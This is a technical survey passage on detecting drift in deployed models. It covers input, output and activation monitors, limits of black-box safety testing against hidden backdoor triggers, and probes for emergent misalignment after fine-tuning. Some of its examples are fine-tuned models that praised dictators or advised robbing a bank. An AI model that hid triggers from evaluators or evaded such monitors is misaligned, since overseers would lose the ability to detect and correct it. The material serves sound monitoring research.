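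*Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) describes a test that shows where √d comes from. The monitor takes two separate samples of n readings, averages each, multiplies the two averages entry by entry and adds up the results. If nothing has shifted, the total varies around zero with a standard deviation of √d/n, because all d entries contribute noise. If the mean has moved by δ, the total centres on δ². The shift stands out from the noise once δ² exceeds √d/n, so n must exceed √d/δ². *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

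If the direction is known, the monitor can reduce each reading to a single number. The average of n such numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√n and moves by the full δ, so n only has to exceed about 1/δ².

For example, with 1,024 activations, a shift of 0.2, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, standard power formulas show that detecting the shift takes about 200 readings if its direction is known and nearly 3,000 if it isn't. The ratio is about 15 rather than √1,024 = 32 because the formulas for the two tests have different constants.

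The direction doesn't have to be exact. A direction at angle θ to the true shift picks up a shift of δ·cos θ, so in this example a single direction beats the general test if it is within about 75 degrees of the true one. A random direction won't work, because in 1,024 dimensions it is typically about 88 degrees off, and the monitor would need roughly 200,000 readings.

The chain rule also explains why one number can be enough. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that a score equal to the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) loses no evidence. For a shift in the mean like this one, that ratio depends only on how far a reading lies along the shift. To compute the score, however, the monitor has to know the shift in advance.

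Testing for drift in a known direction also does not always require access to the model's internals. A hospital that expects its patient population to get older can test for a change in age, a one-dimensional test on the inputs. Internal access is more useful for a property that no column of the input data records, such as how far a conversation has shifted an assistant from its usual manner.

### Concept drift without labels

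Pure concept drift does not change the distribution of the inputs or of anything a frozen model computes from them, including its activations. A monitor with access to all of this but no labels is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm than if there had been no drift, however long it runs.

Papers often blur the distinction between a change in the inputs and a change in the correct answers, partly because their terms differ. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the first "virtual drift" and the second "real drift". According to *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), many methods that claim to detect concept drift monitor only the inputs, assuming that both change together.

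*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested the argument on 1.37 million loans. Changing the loan outcomes but not the applicants' features left all four label-free measures unchanged in every time window. This was guaranteed because none of the measures used the outcomes, so the result is more a check on the software than new evidence.

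A modest number of labels can be enough to detect a rise in a model's error rate. Suppose the radiologists' stricter definition of pneumonia raises the rate from 10% to 15%. New diagnoses for about 250 randomly chosen patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Pham and colleagues built CDSeer, a drift detector that needs few labels and no access to the model's internals. It sorts recent cases into clusters, asks experts to label a sample from each, and extends those labels to similar cases. The experts are meant to label no more than about 1% of cases. CDSeer then trains a second model on the labeled cases and counts how often the deployed model disagrees with it. A rising rate of disagreement suggests that what the deployed model learned is out of date. On a private dataset from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer used 99% fewer labels than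 the best earlier method of its kind, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 57.1% better.

In finance, labels can take even longer to arrive than in hospitals. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for suspected fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

Even with labels, the error rate can be misleading. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues point out in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (2022) that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, or stay the same while the best possible model changes. If a hospital starts to receive blurrier images, the model's error rate may rise even though no retraining would help. In the earlier example of younger and older patients, the error rate stayed at 30% while the model became wrong about both groups.

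Hinder and colleagues also proved that concept drift and an outdated model are equivalent in one case. If the available models are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, and squared error measures the quality of their probabilities, then P(y|x) has changed exactly when no single model does well in both periods. With less flexible models, this equivalence no longer holds. Data drift alone can change which linear regression fits best, because a straight line that suits one range of inputs may not suit another.

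A monitor that uses labels can also miss a very large data drift. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated pairs of numbers x and y, both with mean 0, in which the average y for a given x was x/2. The monitor scored how plausible each y was for its x, using this formula. When both means moved to 2, y was on average 1 higher than the formula predicted, and the monitor's winnings passed 10^255. When the mean of x moved to 20 and the mean of y to 10, the formula still held and the monitor detected nothing.

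Predictions of y were just as accurate after the larger shift as before it, so a user who cared only about those predictions did not need an alarm. A simple test on x would have detected the shift immediately. The two monitors differed in what they compared, and neither had access to any internals.

### Random tests of a changed model

Once the weights can change, the data-processing inequality no longer rules out finding evidence inside the model that its inputs and outputs lack. For example, a fine-tuned model may answer every ordinary prompt as before and behave differently only on rare ones.

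Suppose that the new model gives a visibly different answer on a share ε of test inputs, and that a tester tries m inputs at random. Each test misses with probability 1 − ε, so the chance of finding at least one difference is

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

If outputs differ on one input in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001), it takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference. If m tests show no difference, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of ε above about 3/m.

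The formula assumes a new random input each time. In the earlier example, a firm sent its chat assistant the same 500 prompts every week. That set has only about a 5% chance of containing a prompt on which the answers differ, and resending it doesn't raise that chance. With 500 new prompts a week, the firm would have a 95% chance of including such a prompt after about 60 weeks, but it would need the old model's answers to the new prompts for comparison. If outputs are random and the changed model misbehaves on only half of its attempts at a relevant prompt, the number of tests needed doubles to about 60,000.

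A difference this rare may still matter. If users' prompts resembled the test prompts, it would appear about 100 times a day in an assistant that handles a million conversations a day.

### Srivastava's bounds

Tests can mislead even without any deception by the model, because users' prompts may not resemble the test prompts at all. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies this case mathematically. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and then sell to someone who lives where it snows constantly.

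In Srivastava's framework, a model misbehaves on certain *trigger inputs*. They make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of the inputs in use. (This δ is a proportion, unlike the distance δ above.) *Loss* is a measure of harm between 0 and 1. Its average is ℓ₁ on trigger inputs and ℓ₀ on all others, and L is the gap |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀|. The goal is to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss in use:

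R_dep = p·ℓ₁ + (1 − p)·ℓ₀,

where p is the actual share of trigger inputs in use.

A *passive* tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on trigger inputs, and proves that any method of estimating R_dep has, on at least one of the two, an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares two models whose risks differ by at least δL. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests is a trigger input, so the tester sees the same outputs from both models and must give both the same estimate. The best estimate is halfway between the two risks, which is wrong by at least δL/2 for either model. The bound has a 4 instead of a 2 because one step of the proof is looser than necessary.

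Suppose ε is 0.0001, δ is 10%, and the model causes the maximum harm on every trigger input and none elsewhere, so L is 1. The bound is then 2.3 percentage points after 1,000 tests and about 0.12 percentage points after 30,000.

An *adaptive* tester can choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs so randomly that no choice of test has more than the usual chance ε of hitting one. The average error in the worst case is then at least

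(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound replaces the passive bound's δ with ε, because triggers scattered this evenly are as rare in use as in testing. With the same numbers and 1,000 tests, it is about 0.002 percentage points, a thousandth of the passive bound. An evaluator who ignored the tests and reported ℓ₀ would be off by only 0.01 points on average. So the adaptive theorem shows that the tester can't find the triggers, but it gives little reason to worry about the error.

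Srivastava uses cryptography to show that an adaptive tester can make a large error. Under standard assumptions, a model can have trigger inputs that no tester could find in feasible time, even though every input in use is a trigger. This result holds only if the tester can't see the inputs in use, because anyone who copied one from a log and sent it to the model would see the bad behaviour immediately.

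### Deployment data in the white-box bound

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box evaluator, who has a probe that detects whether a trigger is active inside the model. Let α₀ be the share of non-trigger inputs on which the probe correctly stays silent, and α₁ the share of trigger inputs on which it correctly fires. The probe's quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate R_dep to within ε_R, with a probability of failure of at most η, from

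(18/(γ²ε_R²))·log(12/η)

samples, where log is the natural logarithm. For γ = 0.8, ε_R = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 samples from deployment and as many again from testing.

The comparison varies both access to the model's internals and access to deployment inputs. Srivastava's definitions allow only the white-box evaluator to sample inputs from deployment. If that evaluator had only test inputs, at most a share ε of them would contain a trigger, the same limit that applies to the black-box evaluator.

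A fairer comparison gives both evaluators the deployment data. Srivastava doesn't make it, but the calculation needs only Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper uses in its own proofs. If harm is visible in the outputs, the black-box evaluator can score n random outputs from deployment and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the required accuracy once n reaches

ln(2/η)/(2ε_R²),

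or about 740 samples for the same ε_R and η. The number doesn't depend on how rare triggers were in testing.

The two figures are only sufficient sample sizes, so their ratio doesn't prove that a probe makes the task harder. But the method behind the larger figure also contains a mistake. The white-box evaluator first estimates p from how often the probe fires. If it fires on a share q of deployment inputs, the estimate is

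p = (q − (1 − α₀))/γ.

For instance, a probe with α₀ = α₁ = 0.9 that fires on 18% of inputs gives p = (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8, or 10%. This step is correct. The evaluator then averages the losses separately for inputs on which the probe fired and those on which it didn't, and corrects these averages to recover ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. The paper's proof of this second correction multiplies each average by the size of its group, but the formula leaves the group sizes out.

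The error can be large. Suppose again that 10% of inputs in use are triggers, with a loss of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, so the true risk is 10%. The probe fires on 18% of inputs, and half of those are false alarms, so the average loss is 0.5 where the probe fires and about 0.012 where it doesn't. From these averages, Srivastava's formula gives estimates of 0.56 for ℓ₁ and −0.05 for ℓ₀, and a total risk of 1.2%. More samples don't help, because the estimate converges to a value well outside the promised 5 points of the true risk.

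Weighting the loss in each group by the group's size corrects the estimate of R_dep, but the result is the average loss over all the samples, which doesn't depend on the probe. In the example, this average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012, or 10%. If the evaluator can score the outputs from deployment, the probe adds nothing to the estimate of average risk.

The theorem could also mean that the losses come from test inputs and only the estimate of p comes from deployment. In that case, with ε = 0.0001, the 62,000 test inputs would include about six triggers among some 6,200 false alarms, and six triggers are far too few to estimate ℓ₁.

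The probe is more useful when harm doesn't show in the outputs, for example when an assistant writes code with a flaw that no reviewer notices. The evaluator can't score the losses in that case, but can still estimate p, the share of inputs on which the trigger is active. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,150 deployment samples are enough to estimate p to within 5 percentage points with this probe. But the evaluator has to know the probe's accuracy precisely. If the true α₀ is 0.89 instead of 0.90, the estimate of p rises from 10% to 11.1%, an error large enough to hide any trigger that affects one input in 10,000.

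Internal access could have a much larger advantage that Srivastava's theorems don't address. Srivastava assumes that the safe and unsafe models give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, but their activations might still differ. If fine-tuning moved the activations on ordinary prompts by 0.2 standard deviations along a known direction, about 200 prompts would reveal the shift, compared with 30,000 random tests of the outputs at ε = 0.0001. Experiments would have to show whether real fine-tuning leaves such traces.

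### Limits of weight inspection

Comparing the new weights with a trusted copy of the old ones reveals any change, however small, without any test prompts, but it doesn't show how the change affects the model's behavior. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, alters the file but not the model's outputs. Fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, with effects that range from trivial to dangerous. To find out how serious the effects are, an investigator has to run the new model on some inputs, which again raises the problem of choosing the right ones. With both sets of weights, the investigator can use gradients to search for the inputs on which the two models disagree most, though the search may miss rare ones.

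*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain simple models can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with access to the complete weights and training data.

That result applies to behaviour already present when the customer received the model. A comparison with the delivered copy would find nothing, since the weights haven't changed. If someone altered the weights later, the comparison would reveal the change, even if nobody could work out why it was made. In this respect, drift monitoring is easier than auditing a model for the first time, as long as the reference copy was sound.

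### Experiments on unknown machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its inputs and outputs, without opening it. The machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives an input symbol, moves to a new state and gives an output that depends only on that state.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. There are always other machines that would have given the same results but that a further experiment would distinguish from it. For example, if the longest sequence tried so far had 20 symbols, a larger machine could behave identically until it receives one particular sequence of 21.

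A limit on the machine's size makes it possible in principle to identify the machine, because only finitely many candidates remain. This helps little in practice with language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts.

Moore also showed that an experimenter who has a machine's full design but doesn't know its current state can sometimes determine the state it ends in. This requires that, for any two of the machine's n states, some experiment can tell them apart. A sequence of at most n(n − 1)/2 inputs is then enough, which for a machine with ten states is at most 45 inputs.

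The engineer Rudolf Kálmán gave the corresponding condition for linear systems in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960). Suppose that a system has n internal numbers, in a vector h, and that

h_(t+1) = F·h_t and y_t = G·h_t,

where y is the output and the matrices F and G describe the design. The system is *observable* if its outputs over time determine h. Kálmán's test is to stack the matrices G, GF, GF² and so on up to GF^(n−1), and check that the result has rank n, meaning that it contains n independent equations for the n unknowns.

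A train moving at constant speed has two internal numbers, its position and its speed. If the output is the position, two readings also give the speed, so the system is observable. If the output is the speed, no number of readings will give the position, because trains in different places can have the same speed.

Kálmán's test doesn't apply directly to neural networks because they aren't linear. But both results depend on the observer knowing the design, which for a neural network means having the weights. An outsider with a complete transcript can therefore use a replay if they also have the weights, but otherwise they have neither the state nor the design.

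Kálmán's condition also helps to interpret internal changes that don't appear in the outputs. In a linear system with a fixed design, an unobservable part of the state never affects the outputs, so someone who cares only about outputs can ignore it. The altered X-ray models of Badea and colleagues looked similar, since their activations changed while their outputs stayed the same, but the researchers checked this only on the images they tried. A change that doesn't affect a neural network's outputs on one set of inputs may affect them on another, or under a different reasoning setting, and further fine-tuning could connect it to the outputs later.

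## Experiments with classifiers on shifted data

Experiments can measure how much a frozen model's activations help detect data drift. Researchers apply the same shift to a set of images and run one detector on the inputs, another on the model's outputs and a third on the activations of one of its layers. If the detector on the activations does best, the reason may be only that activations summarize images well, which an encoder outside the model can also do. The most useful experiments therefore also run a detector on an outside encoder's features.

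### Early tests on digits and small photographs

In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared ways of summarizing images before testing for drift. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They added noise to the images, rotated and zoomed them, made tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, and removed images of one class. The shifts varied in strength and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at a 5% significance level.

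| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one KS test each | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained autoencoder, with MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| The classifier's probabilities, one KS test each | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's final answers | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old and new images, told apart by a second classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

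The classifier's ten probabilities worked best for detecting shifts at all three sample sizes. With 1,000 images they detected 70% of shifts, against 46% for the final answers alone, so a customer who can't see the probabilities will miss many more shifts. Part of that gap may come from the statistical tests, which have to differ for the two kinds of output.

None of the detectors used the classifier's hidden layers, so the experiment can't show whether using them would have worked even better. It does show that a useful representation can come from outside the monitored model. With 100 images, an MMD test on features from the untrained autoencoder detected 43% of shifts, while the same test on raw pixels detected 28%.

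Detection rates differed greatly between shifts. With 10,000 images, the test on probabilities detected weak noise only 10% of the time. When the new images all came from one class and some were also rotated or zoomed, it needed just 20 images to detect the shift every time. The 70% average depends on the mix of shifts tested, so it doesn't estimate how often the method would detect drift in use.

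### Changes of patients and scanners

Medical archives allow more realistic tests, because researchers can change the mix of patients or scanners without altering any image. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They drew each test set 200 times, usually with 100 to 1,000 images, and compared it with 1,000 to 4,000 reference images. One detector ran KS tests on the model's probabilities, and the others ran MMD on features from various encoders.

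The output test was best at detecting changes in how common a disease was. With 1,000 images, the feature-based detectors found fewer than half of these changes on average. The feature-based detectors were better at detecting changes in patients or scanners. On the chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women, no better than its false-alarm rate. On 250 mammogram exams, or about 1,000 images, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while every feature-based detector except one with random weights detected at least 80%.

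This advantage of features over outputs didn't require access to the model. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the monitored model's own features with those of self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. With 250 images, the self-supervised encoders detected 85% of the changes in the share of women, and with 1,000 they detected all of them. The model's own features did worse, and on one set of X-rays they failed to reveal a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with large samples. One of the best encoders had learned only from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

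This is probably because, as noted earlier, a classifier's features tend to leave out information its task doesn't need. However, Roschewitz and colleagues read only the last layer, and earlier layers may keep more of that information.

The best overall detector combined the model's probabilities with self-supervised features. With 1,000 images, it detected almost every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. A hospital that has its own X-rays and receives the model's probabilities could run it without the vendor's help.

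The same two ingredients can also help find the cause of an alarm. In the earlier example, an outbreak and a badly adjusted scanner each raised a classifier's flag rate to 55%. Roschewitz and colleagues first estimate from the probabilities how common the disease has become, then resample the reference images to match. If the features no longer differ, they attribute the shift to the disease rate; otherwise, they conclude that the images themselves have changed. With 1,000 images and no new diagnoses, this procedure correctly identified 95% of changes in the disease rate and 85% of cases in which both things had changed.

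Kore and colleagues found outputs more useful for detecting changes in the mix of patients. They altered the mix of ages, sexes, hospitals and types of patient in samples of 4,000 chest X-rays. A test on the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as one that also used features from a separate autoencoder, and a test on the autoencoder's features alone was usually less sensitive than the combined test. This may be because their classifier gave probabilities for 14 conditions, which can reflect much more about a patient than the single probability, for pneumonia, that the chest X-ray models of Roschewitz and colleagues gave.

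The choice of encoder may also matter. In the earlier experiment, Kore and colleagues needed 4,000 images to detect the shift created by filling 40% of the sample with men. If half the patients were men before, their share rose to 70%. This 20-point change is about as large as the fall from 44% to 25% women, which the self-supervised encoders detected with 1,000 images. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different archives. Neither detector used the monitored model's internals.

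### Outside encoders in place of the model's own features

*Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (Piano, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of what a monitor loses without internal access. It compares each monitored model's own features with features from two outside networks: an ordinary image classifier and an autoencoder trained on LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images.

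The experiments covered three models. The first classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the drift consisted of adversarial images, which look normal but which the model misclassifies. The second read grey handwritten digits and began to receive coloured ones. The third divided invoices into parts such as the header and the table, and began to receive invoices with a coloured background or a picture behind the text. Each window held 1,000 images. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing windows with drift from windows without it, when 10% or 20% of the images had changed.

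| Drift | Model's own features | Outside classifier | Outside autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial photographs | 0.603; 0.836 | 0.654; 0.856 | 0.648; 0.887 |
| Coloured digits | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.590; 0.839 | 0.988; 1.000 |
| Invoices with a coloured background | 0.975; 1.000 | 0.822; 0.997 | 0.878; 0.995 |
| Invoices with a background picture | 0.503; 0.536 | 0.752; 0.983 | 0.500; 0.817 |

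The largest drop was on coloured digits, where the AUROC with 10% of the images changed fell from 1.000 to 0.590. The outside classifier in that test was trained only on CIFAR-10. The autoencoder, which had much broader training, scored 0.988 on the same digits, so most of the drop came from a poor choice of encoder. When at least 30% of the images had changed, both outside encoders scored above 0.95 in all four tests.

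For the invoices, Piano and colleagues assumed that the monitor had no information about the model's design or training data. The outside encoders were less sensitive than the model's own features to coloured backgrounds and more sensitive to pictures. An earlier study had found that pictures hardly affected this model's performance, so the weak response of its own features to them may have been an advantage. An alarm about them would have sent someone to investigate a harmless change.

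Piano and colleagues conclude that a model's own features usually track its loss of performance more closely. However, they didn't run a detector on the model's outputs, which may have been equally insensitive to the pictures.

### Alarms without lost accuracy

Some of the drift these detectors found was harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their detectors found the shift, but accuracy didn't fall. The detectors also found harmless drift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as two random samples. The 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

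Badea and colleagues measured how well alarms correspond to harm. They made 30 changes to chest X-rays, including blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast, and ran two models on the results. A monitor on the activations raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one on the scores for five diseases did so in 52%. They didn't test alarms on features from an outside encoder, so the gap doesn't show that internal access was necessary. Much of what the activation monitor detected also didn't affect the diagnoses. For a typical image change, about 87% of the squared size of the movement in the activations was in directions that can't affect the five scores.

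They then tried to predict how much each change had harmed the model. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). They fitted a simple formula on one model and nine types of image change, then tested it on the other model and the tenth type. Always guessing the average harm gave an error of 0.0148. Using the shift in the model's average probabilities reduced this to 0.0068, while using the activations gave no reliable improvement.

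The advantage of outputs over activations depended on how Badea and colleagues defined harm. When they defined it as a loss in AUROC, the activations predicted it better, and the average probabilities did worse than guessing the average loss. The Brier score somewhat favours the output monitor because both are calculated from the same probabilities.

In an extra experiment with two other networks, Badea and colleagues altered the activations just enough to raise all five disease scores. The two larger alterations made the predictions worse, and the output monitor raised an alarm every time. The activation monitor raised no alarms, so a general test on activations can miss a small change that makes predictions worse.

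One study reports that activations reveal errors that are not apparent from outputs, but its evidence is weak. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a detector to predict which CIFAR-10 images a classifier would get wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.79, while confidence-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. But the three training runs scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one run did no better than chance. The near-chance result for confidence is also suspicious, because a classifier is usually less confident when it is wrong. The new detector was also trained on labelled errors, so its advantage may come partly from the labels. The experiment tested whether errors on single images could be predicted and did not test drift detection.

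Another way to reduce irrelevant alarms is to find out where the model is weak. In *Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a decision tree on labelled cases to predict where a black-box model makes mistakes. They recommend retraining only if more of the new cases fall into those regions. Their example is a model that predicts income and has seen few people with doctorates. An influx of such people could lower its accuracy, while more people with bachelor's degrees would do little damage. The method needs some labels but no access to the model's internals. It assumes that the correct answers for given inputs haven't changed.

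Harmless drift can still be worth knowing about. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, because its patients once had that mix. If the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, the monthly check gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the patient mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2% until someone changes the sample. An alarm about the inputs would be a reason to change it.

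### Changes in the correct answers

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested monitors on concept drift in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They used a survey about mental health in technology jobs and a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. They fitted a causal model, a set of equations for how each answer depends on others, and used it to generate artificial respondents. They then weakened the link between having problems at work and seeking treatment by up to 50% in 20 steps, as if more people had begun to treat themselves.

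The classifier's precision, here the share of people it flagged who had sought treatment, fell from 78% to 69%. None of the input monitors gave a reliable warning. One raised an alarm if any of the 22 inputs changed by more than a fixed amount, which happened at 14 of the 21 stages, including the baseline. But its alarms began when the link had weakened by only 5%, and they didn't track the size of the drift. The causal model generated the inputs in the same way throughout, so these were false alarms caused by sampling noise.

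The input monitors therefore could not have detected this drift, and neither could a monitor inside the classifier. Even the true labels gave little warning on their own. The share of respondents who had sought treatment stayed about the same, and a KS test on the labels gave a p-value below 0.05 at only one stage. To detect this drift, a monitor has to compare each label with the model's prediction for that person.

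Lafrance and colleagues also calculated how waiting for labels delays an alarm, assuming 300 new respondents a day. A monitor that received labels immediately raised an alarm when the link had weakened by 15%. When labels arrived a week late, the link had weakened by 25% before the monitor raised an alarm. When they arrived a month late, the monitor raised no alarm during the five-week simulation.

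Their method is most useful before deployment, for finding which changes would hurt a model. They tested the five inputs on which the classifier relied most, and weakening the link pushed precision permanently below 70% for only one of them. This result depends on simple equations fitted to a survey from a single point in time, which can't establish causation by itself.

A monitor that receives labels can also distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the correct answers. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) trains two classifiers to tell old cases from new ones, one using only the inputs and the other using the true labels as well. In the earlier example of radiologists who adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the first classifier can do no better than chance, but the second can because patients with a certain shadow but no pneumonia diagnosis are now more common.

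If the labels help in this way, Oda's detector reports "real" drift, which means concept drift. If the inputs have changed but the labels add nothing, it reports "virtual" drift, or data drift. It reports "incomparable" when the old and new inputs barely overlap. The first classifier can then identify almost every new case from the inputs alone, so the labels add nothing even if the correct answers have changed.

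Oda tested the detector on 40 artificial streams of 20,000 cases. Twenty contained concept drift, ten data drift and ten no drift. The detector caught every drift, identified its type correctly and raised no false alarms, although 40 runs can't rule out an error rate of up to about 9%. An inputs-only detector missed all the concept drift. ADWIN, which tracks errors, missed 60% of the drift in one of the two sets of concept-drift streams. The new detector took 500 to 1,650 cases to respond, which was slower than some of the others on large changes. "Incomparable" was not the correct answer for any of the streams, so the detector's ability to give that answer remains untested.

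Oda's detector compares only the data, so it needs no access to the deployed model. However, it can't detect concept drift until the labels arrive. Delaying the labels by 1,000 cases delayed the concept drift alarm by the same amount but didn't affect the data drift alarm.

Oda also measured the value of knowing the type of drift. Retraining with 2,000 labels raised accuracy from 60% to 86% after one kind of concept drift. After data drift, it raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%, so almost all of that labelling effort was wasted.

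### Artificial and natural drift

Researchers who create a shift know what changed and when, so they can count a monitor's misses and false alarms. But artificial shifts can't show which changes are common in practice, or how often several happen together. The way researchers create a shift can also determine which monitor succeeds.

In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts how patients will respond to treatment. They simulated drift by randomly changing the model's predicted probabilities. This is a fair way to compare output monitors, but it can't test whether a new scanner would affect the outputs at all.

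In this comparison, a better reference did improve detection without any additional access to the model. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of drift detected, was 0.671 for a single monitor that pooled four sites and averaged 0.774 for separate monitors that compared each site with its own past data. The results varied a lot between simulations, and two of the sites had fewer than 15 reference patients.

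Drift detectors are harder to evaluate on natural drift because nobody knows exactly when it began. Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 at a hospital group in Ontario as a test case. The pandemic brought X-rays with a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage and fewer patients with other diseases. They compared samples of 500 images from different months. The classifier's AUROC hardly changed, but the detector that combined the classifier's outputs with a separate autoencoder raised an alarm for both the start and the end of the first wave, though with a delay.

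Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, followed a recommendation model through eight years of Amazon reviews. Simple distances between old and new embeddings signalled drift an average of 87 days before performance fell. Measures that compared the whole distribution of embeddings often detected drift later but raised fewer false alarms. The 87-day lead is hard to interpret because a detector that raises many false alarms will raise some of them before a drop by chance. The baseline was the model's own performance, so the result also doesn't show whether embeddings from an outside network would have warned as early.

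## Experiments that read fine-tuned language models from inside

In several recent experiments, researchers looked for the traces that fine-tuning leaves inside a language model and tested how well a monitor can use them. Most of these experiments induce emergent misalignment, a kind of disposition drift.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The rate of misbehaviour depended heavily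 on the questions, at 20% on eight they had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

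The effect can be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples cured the misalignment almost at once, then traced most of this quick recovery to differences in response length. It also found only limited evidence of the stable internal signs that a white-box monitor would need to detect emergent misalignment.

### How to build a trait direction

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from trait directions. They started with the model before fine-tuning. For a trait such as harmlessness, five system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message) told the model to be safe, and five told it to disregard safety. They combined each with 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", to get 150 prompts on each side.

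The model doesn't have to answer any of them. For each prompt, Nghiem and colleagues record the activations h of one layer at the last token before the answer would begin. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖.

They then save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 10 steps of fine-tuning and run the same 115 neutral prompts through each one. If h̄_k is the average activation vector at checkpoint k and h̄_0 is the average before fine-tuning, the drift along the trait is

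Δs = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) under the safe instructions and (1, 1) under the unsafe ones. The difference is (3, 4), which scaled to length 1 gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average on neutral prompts from (2, 3) to (1.5, 2), the harmlessness reading falls from 3.6 to 2.5, so the drift is −1.1. Dividing the drift by the length of h̄_0 makes it comparable between models.

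Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to the model's answers. Each vector is the average activation over answers that show a trait, minus the average over answers that don't. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused, and adding or subtracting them could control those changes.

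A persona vector v can also screen training data before any drift has happened. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for a prompt x with training answer y:

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where y′ is the answer the model gives now and a is the activation vector. If the training answer reads 2.5 and the model's own answer reads 0.5, training on that example should push the model towards the trait. Kowal and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining produced a less misaligned model. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 142 seconds, against 1,161 for a standard method based on gradients. Only someone who holds the training data can do this.

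Evidence also suggests that such directions help cause the behaviour. Nadaf found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. However, removing the directions Nadaf found also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

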